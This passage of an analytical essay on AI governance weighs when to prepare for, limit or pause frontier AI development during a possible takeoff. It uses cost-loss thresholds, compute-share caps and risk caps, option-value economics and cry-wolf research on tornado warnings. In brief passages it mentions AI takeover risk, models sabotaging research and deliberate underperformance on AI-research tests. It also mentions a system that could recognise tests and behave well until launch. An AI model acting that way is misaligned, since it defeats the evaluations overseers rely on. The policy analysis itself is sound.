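If companies find ways around the limit, so that it averts only 10% of the loss, the limit becomes better than preparation at a credence of 6.2%, but a pause becomes better than the limit at 3.4%. The limit is therefore never the best choice, because anyone confident enough to prefer it to preparation would prefer a pause to either. The best policy switches directly from preparation to a pause at 3.9%. The limit would have to avert about 15% of the loss to be the best choice at some credence.

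These results all depend on *L*. If *L* is a quarter of a year's output, the low estimate, the three thresholds in the table rise to 2%, 35% and 91%.

### Preparing without slowing down

IFP recommends 23 measures the United States could take before anyone decides to slow AI development. It wants at least $84 million a year for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the government's main body for testing AI, and $80 million a year for early warning of new pathogens. Chips for testing ways to verify an agreement might cost tens of millions. The 0.01% in the table is about $10 billion, far more than these three items combined. Some other recommendations, such as expanding the electricity supply, could cost much more, but they have purposes besides managing a takeoff.

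IFP used five criteria to choose the measures. They should target only AI development that could lead to serious and irreversible harm, and slow the spread of existing AI as little as possible. They should cost little, or bring clear benefits, even if automated research turns out to be harmless. They should not systematically disadvantage cautious companies and countries, or create a regulator likely to be misused.

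The criterion about harmless automation requires the cost of a false alarm to be low. If a measure's benefits at least equal its cost even without a takeoff, its threshold is zero or lower, and people can support it however unlikely they think a takeoff is. The last two criteria guard against measures that backfire.

Preparation averts little of the loss by itself, but it changes the thresholds for the other responses. IFP notes that better defences against cyberattacks and disease could raise the level of danger at which slowing down becomes necessary. If these defences cut *L* by a fifth, the threshold for the limit would rise from 2.2% to 2.7%, and for the pause from 5.7% to 7.1%.

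Verification, by contrast, makes the intermediate responses possible. IFP says that, by some optimistic counts, barely 50 people in the world work on technical ways to verify how others use their chips. It warns that without progress, "pacing" could become a euphemism for pausing. In the example, a government without a workable limit would do too little at credences between 2.2% and 3.9%, and would pause unnecessarily between 3.9% and 5.7%.

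Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, similarly distinguish an "Off Switch", the legal and technical capacity to stop AI development, from a decision to use it. They favour an eventual worldwide halt, but argue that even people who doubt the need for one have reasons to want the capacity.

### Four ways to slow down

The AI Futures Project proposes four options for the United States:

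| Option | What it costs | What it protects against | What inspectors must observe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temporary halt | All progress in frontier models while it lasts | More capable models, including internal ones | That all working chips serve outside customers and nothing they produce goes into training |
| Minimum shares of computing power, such as 70% for customers and 25% for safety | Slower progress, especially at lower capability levels | A takeoff too fast for safety research to keep up | How companies use all of their chips, and whether they publish their safety work |
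| Nine-month lag before a model may help with AI research | Slower research once models do much of it | A fast feedback loop, and new models sabotaging research | Which models do AI research, and when their training ended |
| Cap on assessed risk, such as 1% a month | Delay when a company can't show that it is safe enough to continue | The risk itself, as assessors judge it | Models, safeguards and plans inside each company |

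The group would start with the halt, although it is the strictest option, because it needs the least preparation. It would then replace the halt with either the shares or the lag, and later with the risk cap. If dangerous capabilities still seemed far away, the government could skip the halt. This order is based on how soon each option could be ready, whereas the cost–loss formula ranks responses as if all were available today.

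Because companies must publish their safety work, regulators don't have to distinguish it from capability research. A company that used its safety share to improve its models would pay for the research and give the results to its competitors. But companies might keep their newest methods out of safety experiments to avoid revealing them, which would make the experiments less useful. The group suggests starting with a safety share of about 5% and raising it if the system works.

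In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (2026), Larsen and Dean develop the idea into a cap on the share of computing power that companies spend on improving capabilities. In their illustration, that share falls from 64% to 19%, while the share serving customers rises from 19% to 51%. Customers would get more service from existing models, so most of the cost would come from better models arriving more slowly. Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion by a year. They think this is probably not enough to prevent an AI takeover, and would use the year to set up something more durable.

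Enforcing such a cap requires a full account of a company's chips. In a longer version of the proposal, *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026), companies log every job and might publish a breakdown every two weeks, which an outside auditor checks. Dean and Larsen argue that extra safeguards could keep the error to about 6%, even if companies tried to cheat. If that means 6% of all computing power, a company that reported 15% might be using 21%, or 40% more than the cap allows. Lifland argues in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (2026) that nearly every other restriction needs the same accounts, because a company could break almost any rule on chips that nobody monitors.

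The lag is unusual because its cost depends heavily on whether a takeoff has begun. When models improve slowly, researchers lose little by using one that is nine months old. If the lag costs 0.5% of a year's output without a takeoff and 5% with one, and averts a quarter of the middle *L*, the formula for four separate costs gives a threshold of about 0.5%. The threshold would be 5% if the lag cost 5% in both cases. The AI Futures Project similarly suggests that people who doubt a fast takeoff may accept the lag because they expect it to change little.

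The length of the wait matters too. According to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has proposed that the law make companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to develop its successors, except for safety work. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait as an experiment, which Häggström (2026) finds hopelessly short in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*. If a takeoff ran through six more generations of models, as he supposes, the waits would add up to 84 days, and the actual delay would be shorter because older models could continue the research in the meantime.

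Anthropic also put off training its next large model by at least six weeks, from November to January. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that smaller-scale research continued. The company will therefore have better methods when training starts, and Amodei acknowledges that these will make up for some of the delay.

A government could instead let companies build new models but delay their public release. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* finds that this would probably preserve the American lead, because Chinese companies would also wait longer for new models to learn from. It estimates that China is six to seven months behind, and that the gap would be 13 to 14 months if Chinese companies could not follow American work so closely. Limits on computing power or automated research would use up some of the lead, but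 probably not all of it. However, delaying releases does little about a takeoff driven by internal models, so this option has a low *e* as well as a low *C*.

### How a risk cap differs from an action threshold

A cap of 1% a month limits the hazard, while an action threshold compares the risk a response would remove with the cost of that response. The two rules can therefore lead to opposite decisions.

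Suppose a company's work carries a 0.5% monthly risk of catastrophe, and better monitoring would halve that risk for a month at a cost of 0.1% of a year's output. If a catastrophe would cost 20 years' output, the monitoring averts an expected loss of 5% of a year's output, 50 times what it costs. The cost–loss rule recommends the monitoring, but the cap doesn't require it because the company's risk is already under 1%. Now suppose a company's risk is 2% a month, but if it stopped, an equally dangerous foreign rival would take its place. The cap requires the company to stop, even though stopping wouldn't reduce the overall risk.

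A cap also implies an unstated price for a catastrophe. Suppose that tightening the cap from 1% to 0.9% would cost 0.5% of a year's output each month, and that the risk removed would not return later. A government that refused to tighten it would be treating a catastrophe as less costly than the loss of five years' output. Few politicians would say so openly, which may be one reason that caps are easier to agree on than prices.

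The total risk depends on how long the cap applies. If three companies each run a 1% risk every month for 18 months, the combined risk is about 42%, close to the AI Futures Project's illustrative target of 40%. Over 30 months it is about 60%. A government that wanted to limit the total would have to lower the monthly cap whenever development took longer than planned.

The AI Futures Project admits that a 1% risk per month is enormously high by other industries' standards. It cites the US Federal Aviation Administration's limit of one in a billion per flight-hour for a catastrophic failure condition. Spread evenly over a month, a 1% risk is about one in 73,000 per hour, or about 14,000 times the aviation limit. An AI failure could also disempower or kill everyone, not just the people on one plane.

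Aviation regulators can ask for a risk of one in a billion because engineers can test parts separately and learn from a long record of flights. The AI Futures Project instead bases its proposed AI cap on the level of risk the United States could achieve on its own without falling behind China, and would adjust the cap if China's policy changed. It also doubts that companies could easily get the risk even as low as 1% during rapid change. The cap is therefore a judgment about what is feasible and doesn't address whether the risk is worth taking.

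The cap has an advantage over the cruder options because it rewards whatever makes development safer, such as choosing a safer algorithm that needs ten times as much computing power or withdrawing a model that was caught misbehaving. A limit on computing power rewards neither, and it slows development most at low capability levels. The AI Futures Project thinks extra time is most valuable later, when stronger models can help with safety research.

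### Rules fixed in advance

A law that depends on a credence won't work, because each official would report a different one. It needs a trigger that people can observe, such as a test score. Companies already use such triggers. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counts twelve companies with published safety policies, and every policy METR had studied by August 2024 set capability thresholds. Amodei wants an agency such as CAISI to block training or deployment above certain capability levels unless safety has improved to match, but Diario TI notes that he proposes no specific levels. OpenAI's leaders suggested flexible limits on how far AI may surpass humans, according to UA.News.

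If a trigger is fixed early, people who disagree about the future can still agree on it. IFP observes that many disputes about slowing down come from different predictions of how much automation is possible. Someone who thinks a threshold will never be reached gives up little by accepting it. Fixing it early also helps because a company about to release a profitable model, or a government afraid of a rival, will find reasons to decide that the evidence isn't strong enough yet.

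Officials who decide at the time, however, can take account of new information, such as a new safety technique, a change in a rival's lead or a flaw in the test. Suppose a fixed trigger leads to the right response in 80% of cases, while officials using their own judgment are right in 95% of cases when they resist pressure and never right when they give in. Judgment is then better only if they resist more than about 84% of the time. That rate seems optimistic when companies worth hundreds of billions of dollars are lobbying them.

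A trigger need not determine the whole response. LawAI's *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* recommends using thresholds for training compute as a filter that prompts closer scrutiny, and updating them as algorithms improve. The same design would suit a capability test. Crossing the threshold could start a short halt automatically, and officials would have to justify ending it. Officials under pressure to do nothing would then tend to leave the halt in place, which favours caution, but false alarms would cause more short halts.

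Companies could try to game any fixed trigger. They could train a model to do badly on tests of AI research, though the AI Futures Project thinks auditors could probably detect this by giving the model extra training on such tasks and reviewing the company's records. Under a lag, a company could declare a model finished and keep improving it. A reader of the AI Futures Project's proposal points out that it is hard to tell when training has ended. Under a compute cap, staff could classify borderline work as safety research without thinking of it as cheating. Dean and Larsen would have companies publish descriptions of perhaps 30 randomly chosen exempt projects, which would make misclassifying work riskier.

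Risk assessments are easier to manipulate because risk can't be measured directly. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, doubts that anyone could specify a risk report that a determined company would find hard to game. He adds that companies promised to treat outside evaluators like employees but have not given them full access. The AI Futures Project expects companies to press assessors for lower estimates. It also warns that a hostile government could use the assessments to punish a company it disliked, which is harder to do with a compute limit that applies equally to all.

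Another reader of its proposal objects that METR's access to Anthropic is voluntary, so the company could withdraw it as soon as a finding threatened to stop a training run. A reply to that comment points out that bank examiners have a legal right of entry. Without a similar right for AI auditors, a company could avoid the stricter responses just when the evidence began to justify them.

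## When waiting for clearer evidence pays

A government that is unsure whether to pause today can reconsider in three months, when auditors will have seen more. The thresholds so far leave out this option because they only compare pausing now with never pausing. A government that follows them may therefore pause today even when it would be better to wait for the next report.

### What it is worth to keep a choice open

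Economists first studied this problem for wild land. Suppose a planner can flood a valley for a dam now or wait. If she waits, she can still flood it later, but if she floods it, she can't restore it. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, and Claude Henry, in separate work the same year, showed that waiting has a benefit that a comparison of average costs and benefits misses. The planner may learn what the valley is worth before she commits. This benefit is called quasi-option value, which the OECD defines as the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible commitment.

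In 1994 Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck defined another option value, for investors, modelled on financial options, which give the holder the right but no duty to buy or sell. Traeger (2013), in *What's the Option?*, explains the difference with an example that fits the dam. Building costs 1 and the benefits are either 4 or 0, with equal chances, so building now gains 1 on average. Suppose a delay reduces the value of both costs and benefits by 10%. If the planner waits and learns nothing, she builds anyway and gains 0.9 on average. If she learns what the benefits will be while she waits, she builds only in the good case, for an average gain of 1.35.

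The quasi-option value, or what learning adds *if she waits*, is 1.35 − 0.9 = 0.45. The Dixit–Pindyck value, or what waiting adds over her best choice if she had to build now or never, is 1.35 − 1 = 0.35. Anthony Fisher later claimed that the two concepts were equivalent, but Mensink and Requate found flaws in his proof (*The Dixit-Pindyck and the Arrow-Fisher-Hanemann-Henry option values are not equivalent*).

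Only a positive Dixit–Pindyck value is by itself a reason to wait. If the delay costs 40% instead of 10%, waiting and learning gains only 0.9, so the planner should build now, even though the quasi-option value is still 0.3. Arguing that waiting has "option value" because more evidence is coming is therefore not enough to show that waiting is right.

The valley example also doesn't show which choice about AI keeps options open. Supporters of a pause can compare further development to flooding the valley, but opponents can say the same of a pause, because it uses money and time that nobody can get back.

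### Two irreversibilities that pull in opposite directions

*Optimal Timing Problems in Environmental Economics* (Pindyck, 2001) considers a pollution policy with both problems. A country can stop emitting a pollutant now, at a cost of $2 billion, or wait ten years to learn whether each ton does $10 or $30 of harm a year. Acting now is better than never acting by an average of $0.5 billion. But waiting saves an expected $1.33 billion in policy costs and adds only $1.24 billion in damage, so the country should wait.

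Small changes in the assumptions reverse the answer. If the pollutant decays at 1% a year instead of 2%, the damage lasts longer and waiting adds $1.49 billion in damage, so the country should act now. It should also act now if it could recover 90% of the cost by cancelling the policy after ten years. If the harm per ton will turn out to be either $0 or $40, with the same average, waiting is better by $0.5 billion. In a fuller model, where the country can act at any time, Pindyck finds that it should wait until the benefits are more than twice the cost.

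Pindyck calls one result a "good news principle". The gain from waiting comes entirely from the case in which the harm turns out to be low and the country has avoided unnecessary spending. The severity of the harm in the other case doesn't matter, as long as the average stays the same. This principle would be a poor guide to a takeoff, because the country in Pindyck's example can still stop polluting after it gets bad news, while a government that waits to learn about a takeoff may find out too late for a pause to help.

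An avoidable threshold is a closer parallel. According to Sims, the sunk cost of an environmental policy often affects its best timing more than the permanence of the damage does. In *Opposing Irreversibilities in Environmental Policy*, Sims and Finnoff (2014) consider both kinds of irreversibility and find that two thresholds should guide policy, one economic and one environmental.

Most of the cost of a pause builds up month by month, so ending the pause early avoids the rest. Some of the cost already incurred can't be recovered, including lives lost while better medicine is delayed and any damage from the first shock to share prices. A company may also need longer to regain a lead than it took to lose it.

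A takeoff is partly reversible too. A company can switch off a dangerous model, as OpenAI did with its prototype in 2026, and a government can restrict the chips that run it. But nobody can take back stolen model weights or a published method. Extinction and a lasting loss of control are irreversible, and the last chance to prevent them may pass long before any harm is visible.

### Pausing now or looking again later

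A simple case combines the two irreversibilities. A government can pause now at a cost of *C*, which prevents the whole loss *L* if a takeoff has begun. Or it can wait until the truth comes out. If there is no takeoff, waiting costs nothing. If there is one, a later pause fails with probability *w*, and the loss is *L*. Otherwise the later pause works and costs *C*. With a credence *p* in a takeoff, pausing now is cheaper when

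$$C < p\,[\,wL+(1-w)C\,]$$

so the threshold for acting now is

$$p^* = \frac{C}{wL+(1-w)C}$$

The table gives this threshold for *C* = 1 and *L* = 20, and for the earlier middle estimates, in which a pause costs 7% of a year's world output and the expected loss is four years' output.

| Chance that a later pause fails (*w*) | Threshold with *C* = 1, *L* = 20 | Threshold with the middle estimates |
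|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 1.75% |
| 0.5 | 9.5% | 3.4% |
| 0.1 | 34% | 15% |
| 0.02 | 72% | 47% |
| 0 | 100% | 100% |

When *w* = 1, waiting is the same as never pausing, so the threshold is again *C/L*. When *w* = 0, the government loses nothing by waiting, so it should pause only when it is certain.

In the first version, for someone with a credence of 20% and a *w* of 0.1, pausing now costs 1 and waiting costs an average of 0.2 × 2.9 = 0.58. If she learned nothing while waiting, her best later choice would be to pause anyway, at an average cost of 1.4. The quasi-option value is therefore 1.4 − 0.58 = 0.82, and the Dixit–Pindyck value is 1 − 0.58 = 0.42.

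The value of *w* depends mostly on the length of the wait. At the constant risk of 7.4% a month used earlier, about a tenth of the expected loss comes in the first month and about half in the first six. A person with a 20% credence should wait a month for decisive evidence, but not six months. In Gan's scenario most of the danger comes near the end, so waiting early would be safer than the constant rate implies. Waiting would be more dangerous if the last chance to intervene passed unnoticed.

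The formula also assumes that waiting settles the question, which none of the 2026 indicators could do. If the later evidence is only as good as the auditor's hypothetical measurement of the speed-up, and the government uses it as well as possible, the 34% threshold falls to about 19%. If waiting brings no evidence, the threshold is 5% whatever *w* is, because any pause worth making is then worth making at once. Other assumptions matter less. For example, the formula assumes that the government won't make a later pause that is bound to fail. If it did, the 34% threshold would fall to 33%.

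### Pauses that end early or produce evidence

So far the government pays the full *C* even if it learns partway through that the alarm was false. Suppose instead that it can lift the pause at that point and avoid a fraction *φ* of the cost. Pausing now is then better when

$$\frac{p}{1-p} > \frac{(1-\varphi)\,C}{w\,(L-C)}$$

With *w* = 0.1, *C* = 1 and *L* = 20, the threshold for pausing falls from 34% to 12% if 75% of the pause's cost is avoidable. If 90% is avoidable, the threshold is 5%, the same as if the government could not review the evidence later. A short pause with an automatic end date can therefore be justified even when the evidence is too weak to justify committing to a full year.

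This assumes that evidence arrives as quickly during a pause as it would otherwise. It might arrive more slowly, because some indicators measure the pace of development, and a pause stops development. If the company isn't training new models, nobody can see whether each new model speeds up research more than the last. The government might then end the pause knowing no more than when the pause began, and *φ* would be zero.

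But a pause could be the only way to get some kinds of evidence. Inspectors could examine internal models that the company would otherwise be too busy to make available. A company could also forbid its researchers to use AI for two weeks and measure how much they slowed down. This would test AI's effect more directly than a staff survey, though it still wouldn't show that progress was accelerating itself. If evidence came only from pausing, the government would learn nothing by waiting, and with 75% of the cost avoidable, the threshold would be about 1.3%.

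### When evidence arrives a little at a time

Meteorologists have a version of the cost–loss model for people who expect a better forecast tomorrow. Jewson, Scher and Messori (2020), in *Decide Now or Wait for the Next Forecast?*, consider the organizer of a Saturday event. She can cancel cheaply on Thursday, cancel at a higher price on Friday, or go ahead and risk a larger loss. Let *C*₂ be the price on Thursday and *C*₁ the price on Friday. She should cancel on Thursday when

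$$C_2 < p'\,C_1 + (1-p')\,\hat{p}\,L$$

Here *p′* is the chance that Friday's forecast will lead her to cancel, and *p̂* is the chance of bad weather if it doesn't. To estimate these, she has to predict Friday's forecast.

Suppose the loss is 1, and cancelling costs 0.05 on Thursday and 0.1 on Friday. She thinks there is a 40% chance that Friday's forecast will be bad enough to make her cancel. If it is, the probability of bad weather will be 50% on average; otherwise it will be 2%. The expected cost of waiting is then 0.4 × 0.1 + 0.6 × 0.02 = 0.052, so cancelling on Thursday is only slightly better. Her overall probability of bad weather on Thursday is already 21%, about four times the simple rule's 5% threshold for cancelling.

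Jewson and colleagues tested their rule on 2,500 simulated pairs of forecasts. When cancelling on Friday cost a tenth of the loss, their rule did clearly better than applying the simple rule on Thursday and again on Friday. When cancelling on Friday cost half the loss or more, the two did equally well. A pause that costs little compared with a takeoff resembles the first case, so checking *C/L* at every new report is likely to trigger pauses too early. However, the size of the advantage is uncertain, because the simulated data fit the rule's assumptions perfectly and the preprint gives a Friday threshold of 0.2 in one case where its own formula gives 0.1.

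Allan Murphy and others developed a different dynamic model in the 1980s, for a grower who faces frost night after night but can lose the crop only once. If the crop survives tonight, she still has to pay for heating, or risk frost, on later nights. If the expected cost of those nights is *E*, saving the crop tonight is worth only *L* − *E*, so the threshold rises from *C*/*L* to *C*/(*L* − *E*). With *C* = 1, *L* = 20 and *E* = 5, it rises from 5% to 6.7%. A pause is likewise worth less if the danger will be just as great when it ends.

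The general theory of such alarms comes from the mathematician Albert Shiryaev's work on "quickest detection" in the early 1960s. A process changes at an unknown moment, and an observer who sees only noisy readings has to decide when to sound an alarm. She incurs a fixed penalty if she sounds it before the change, and a penalty for each period of delay if she sounds it afterwards. Shiryaev proved that the best rule is to keep updating the probability that the change has happened and sound the alarm when it first crosses a fixed level. That level rises with the penalty for a false alarm and falls with the penalty for delay.

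For example, suppose the auditor, whose readings average 1.2 without a takeoff and 2.0 with one, starts with a credence of 2%. A takeoff that hasn't begun has a 2% chance of beginning each month. She gets readings of 1.5, 1.7 and 1.8, and after each one she adds the chance that a takeoff has begun since the previous reading, then multiplies her odds by the likelihood ratio. Her credence rises to 2.4%, then 7%, then 21%. None of these readings alone would have moved her from 2% to a threshold of 10%, which takes a reading of 1.94, but together they take her well past it. As before, the calculation holds only if the readings don't share a cause.

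Shiryaev's theory also implies that, at strict alarm levels, making a false alarm ten times less likely delays detection by about another month if the indicator is as good as this one, with averages two standard deviations apart. If the averages are only half a standard deviation apart, the added delay is about 16 months, nearly the whole of an 18-month takeoff. Demanding near-certainty from weak indicators can therefore have the same effect as deciding never to pause.

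In his basic problem, every month of delay adds the same loss. In a takeoff, the later months are probably much more dangerous than the early ones, so the alarm should also depend on how long a takeoff may have been under way.

### Learning by waiting and learning by doing

Whether delay is useful also depends on where the evidence comes from. *Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) distinguishes learning by waiting, where the dangers of a technology become clearer with time, from learning by doing, where people discover them by building or using more of it.

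In a 2024 model by Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman, a new technology raises productivity but might turn out to cause a disaster. Society learns by waiting, becoming more confident in the technology as time passes without a disaster. The best policy is to adopt it slowly at first and faster later. If the possible damage grows with the technology's productivity, faster technical progress can be a reason to adopt it more slowly.

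Joshua Gans reached nearly the opposite conclusion in 2025 by assuming that regulators learn about harms from actual use. Delay then postpones both the benefits and the discovery of problems, so faster adoption can be better, especially if people can later reverse it. His argument suits harms such as fraud or biased decisions, which appear in small numbers before they become widespread. It is much weaker for a takeoff, because regulators might get proof of the danger only from the catastrophe itself. A government could still allow small-scale experiments, where mistakes are recoverable.

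Koh and Sanguanmoo combine both kinds of learning. In their model, a company chooses how far to scale up a technology and can't scale it back down. The company knows at least as much as the regulator but cares less about harm to others or gains more from success. The regulator doesn't know exactly what the company wants or what it will learn. Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that an *adaptive speed limit* gives the regulator the best worst-case guarantee. This is a cap on how far the company may go by each date, which the regulator revises as evidence arrives. The regulator sets the cap by working out how fast it would go if it controlled the technology itself and had only its own information.

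The company may go slower than the cap, and the regulator should let it. Suppose the cap allows a model with ten times the computing power of the last one, but the company sees something alarming in private tests and stops at three times. Because the company is more eager to proceed than society is, a risk that makes it hesitate would worry society even more. The cap therefore uses the company's private knowledge of danger without requiring the company to reveal anything. An earlier paper, *Robust Technology Regulation* (2024), contains a similar result for quotas that tighten or loosen with the regulator's beliefs.

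Koh and Sanguanmoo also prove that, if the technology has a finite number of possible levels, the adaptive speed limit is the only such policy that the regulator will still want to follow later. This is useful for a government that can't bind its successors. In their model, a pause is a cap that stays at the present level until better news arrives. But the model has only one company, so the result doesn't cover a rival that ignores the cap. The regulator must also be able to measure how far the technology has advanced, which is hard for companies' internal AI models.

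Evidence about how productive safety research is can also be valuable, even if it doesn't show whether a takeoff has begun. Under Gan's milder plan, customers lose 4.1% of five years' services instead of 13%, but the plan stays under his risk ceiling only if safety research is as productive as he assumes. Measuring that productivity better could therefore be worth up to 9% of those services.

### A launch that depends on test results

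Bostrom's earlier models give a launch date in advance. In another version, developers test a finished system and decide as the results come in. They start by treating seven levels of risk, from 1% to 99%, as equally likely. Safety work reduces the risk, and they run another test each time it falls by a fifth. A system with a 30% risk of causing a catastrophe fails the test 30% of the time.

Each of these tests is weak, but their evidence accumulates. The average risk is 50% before any safety work and 40% by the first test. Passing that test lowers the developers' estimate to 24%, while failing raises it to 64%. If the system also passes the second test, the estimate falls to 13%, compared with 32% after the same safety work without testing. The tests are better at identifying very risky systems than at distinguishing a 10% risk from a 20% one.

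The best policy usually delays the launch briefly, by no more than a year or two unless the system started out very dangerous. Unlike a fixed date, it allows an earlier launch after repeated passes and a later one after repeated failures. Bostrom attributes the small measured gain from testing partly to his assumption that the tests are infrequent and insensitive. But his model is generous in assuming that a dangerous system fails tests as often as its true risk implies, since a real one might recognize a test and behave well until the launch.

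Waiting means something different here than in the two-period case. Bostrom's developers hold back the dangerous step while they learn, so their wait is itself a kind of pause, whereas a government that waits before pausing lets development continue. Three months of testing could therefore be a reason to delay a launch but a poor reason to delay a pause. Bostrom adds that tests are valuable only if the people in charge are willing and able to change their decision based on the results.

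## What false alarms do to later warnings

A needless pause could also make people less willing to act on the next warning, a cost that the earlier estimates of *C* left out. Researchers call this the cry-wolf effect.

*The Boy Who Cried Wolf Revisited* (Roulston and Smith, 2004) begins with the fable. If six villagers each lose an hour's work worth $10 when they respond to a shout, and a wolf would take three sheep worth $200 each, the cost–loss ratio *C/L* is $60/$600, or 10%. The boy should shout whenever he thinks a wolf is more than 10% likely, even though as many as nine in ten of his shouts could then be false alarms. But the villagers stop responding after two or three false alarms, so to save the sheep he has to allow for their impatience.

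### A threshold for people who stop responding

Let *c* be *C/L*, let *p*w be the probability at which a forecaster issues a warning, and let *q* be the compliance rate, the chance that people act on it. If false alarms don't affect compliance, the best *p*w is *c*, as in the standard rule. Roulston and Smith assume instead that *q* rises with *p*w, because a forecaster who waits until she is more confident gives fewer false alarms. In their simplest case, *q* equals *p*w and all forecast probabilities from 0 to 100% are equally common. The average cost, as a fraction of *L*, is then

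$$J = \tfrac12 + q\left[c\,(1-p_w) - \tfrac12\,(1-p_w^2)\right]$$

The first ½ is the cost of never acting, since the event happens half of the time. Inside the bracket are the cost of protection and the loss it averts. Setting *q* = *p*w and minimizing *J* gives

$$p_w^* = \frac{2c+\sqrt{4c^2-6c+3}}{3}$$

When the cost–loss ratio is close to zero, the best threshold is 1/√3, or about 58%, although under the standard rule it would also be close to zero. The table applies the formulas to the villagers' ratio of 10%.

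| Warning threshold | Warnings that prove false | Compliance | Average cost (fraction of *L*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10%, if everyone always complied | 45% | 100% | 0.095 |
| 10% | 45% | 10% | 0.46 |
| 59% | 21% | 59% | 0.33 |

Raising the threshold lowers the cost by 28%, but the cost is still three and a half times what it would be if everyone complied. Roulston and Smith note that the UK Met Office used a threshold of about 60% for early warnings of severe weather. Poor compliance might justify that threshold, which otherwise looks much too high for events with a low *C/L*.

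A more general version of the model sets compliance to *p*w raised to a power *λ*, which measures how much people mind false alarms, and allows for confident forecasts being rare. Adjusting the threshold helps most when *C/L* is low, confident forecasts are fairly common and people are only moderately intolerant of false alarms. With a *C/L* of 1% and a *λ* of 0.2, the best threshold is about 30%. Warning at 30% instead of 1% raises compliance from 40% to 79% and cuts the average cost by more than half. Adjusting the threshold hardly helps when *C/L* is 50%, and it saves less than 5% when people respond only to near-certain warnings and such warnings are very rare.

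Warnings of a takeoff may belong in that last category. Nobody has measured *λ* for the people who would have to respond to these warnings. Even for weather, Roulston and Smith say the relationship between thresholds and compliance is poorly understood. They add that people may copy their neighbours or react mainly to recent false alarms, in which case the best threshold would change over time.

Their result also applies to whoever issues a warning, not to whoever decides whether to act on it. It fits an adviser or a group of scientists appealing to companies that are free to ignore them. A government that can enforce a pause can make companies comply even if they don't believe the warning, so it has less reason to wait for 58%. But it still needs enough public support to pass the law and keep it in force.

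### What tornado warnings reveal

Tornadoes provide much of the evidence, because about three-quarters of US tornado warnings are false alarms. Forecasters call this share the false-alarm ratio. (It differs from the false-alarm rate used earlier, which is the share of cases *without* an event that set off an alarm.)

*False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (Simmons and Sutter, 2009) compared casualties from US tornadoes between 1986 and 2004 in areas with different false-alarm ratios, controlling for factors such as tornado strength and warning time. An increase of one standard deviation in the ratio was associated with 12 to 29% more expected deaths and 14 to 32% more injuries. This is the most worrying result in the literature, but it is indirect because the data record who was hurt, not who ignored a warning. Some unmeasured difference between areas could also explain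 part of the pattern.

According to The Christian Science Monitor's *Tornado watchers are missing more storms, giving shorter notice*, US forecasters have since raised their threshold for issuing warnings, while their skill has not changed. As a result, they gave fewer false alarms but missed more tornadoes and left residents less time to take cover.

Loss of trust could explain why false alarms lead to casualties. *False Alarms and Missed Events* (Ripberger, Silva and colleagues, 2015) found that people who thought their warnings were inaccurate trusted the National Weather Service less, and that people with less trust were less likely to say they would take shelter. The researchers surveyed 4,006 people in tornado-prone regions in September 2012 and matched their answers to official records (Ripberger and colleagues, conference presentation, 2013). Perceptions of accuracy partly reflected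 the warnings and tornadoes people had experienced. However, the survey asked about a hypothetical warning, and people may behave differently in a real one.

Trainor, Nagele and colleagues asked about real behaviour instead in *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect*, interviewing 804 people by telephone within weeks of 17 weather events between 2008 and 2010. Nearly 65% rated the frequency of false alarms in their area at only 1 or 2 out of 10, although in most areas more than half of the warnings were false. A county's actual false alarm ratio did not predict what its residents believed about false alarms once the researchers controlled for other factors. But each extra percentage point in that ratio was associated with about 2% lower odds that someone took protective action.

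That result is hard to explain if false alarms affect behavior only by making people consciously distrust warnings. People might learn from experience that warnings usually come to nothing without being able to estimate how often, or some other feature of these counties might discourage people from acting. Trainor and colleagues urge caution about the finding, and only 11% of the households they tried to reach took part.

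Lim, Liu and Egnoto, in *Cry Wolf Effect?*, found nearly the opposite in four online surveys of 4,162 people in the southeastern United States in 2016. Respondents put the false-alarm ratio at 39% on average, when the actual average for their counties was about 87%. The actual ratio did not predict whether people said they had taken action after a warning, but those who thought false alarms were more common were slightly more likely to say they had. After a false alarm, 58% expected to listen to future warnings more and 38% expected to second-guess them. Respondents typically felt relief and gratitude, with little change in anger. Lim and colleagues conclude that fears of a complacent public may be overblown and that undecided forecasters should issue the warning.

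Trainor and colleagues cite a 1998 study by Kirstin Dow and Susan Cutter as evidence that false alarms about hurricanes do not significantly affect people's later decisions to evacuate. However, a hurricane that changes course usually does damage somewhere else, so people who evacuated can see that the danger was real.

### Why the studies disagree

These studies measure different things. Official false alarm ratios and people's impressions of them are almost unrelated, with a correlation of about 0.01 in Lim and colleagues' data, so a study of one can't refute a study of the other. Surveys can also miss changes that affect the number of deaths. If false alarms lead only a few more people in each county to ignore a warning, a survey of a few hundred people will probably not detect the change, but those few may account for many of the deaths.

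The direction of cause and effect is uncertain too. Someone who goes to the basement at every warning has more reason to remember the times when nothing happened. This could explain why people in the southeastern surveys who noticed more false alarms were also more likely to take action, even if false alarms don't encourage action.

Chance variation in the southeastern data could also easily hide a modest cry-wolf effect. About 30% of respondents lived in counties where every warning in the previous five years had been false, and the average county had fewer than 13 warnings in that time. With so few warnings, chance alone would produce a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points in the false alarm ratios of otherwise identical counties, compared with about 14 in the data.

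In a laboratory experiment with 354 participants, LeClerc and Joslyn (2015), in *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather-Related Decision Making*, asked people to decide whether to salt a town's roads. A computer gave them advice based on the overnight forecast, and the rate of false alarms varied between groups. Very high and very low rates both led to worse decisions, but lowering the rate slightly had no significant effect on compliance. The researchers described the cry-wolf effect as significant but only moderate, as quoted in InsuranceNewsNet's *Bad Weather Warnings Most Effective If Probability Included, New Research Suggests*.

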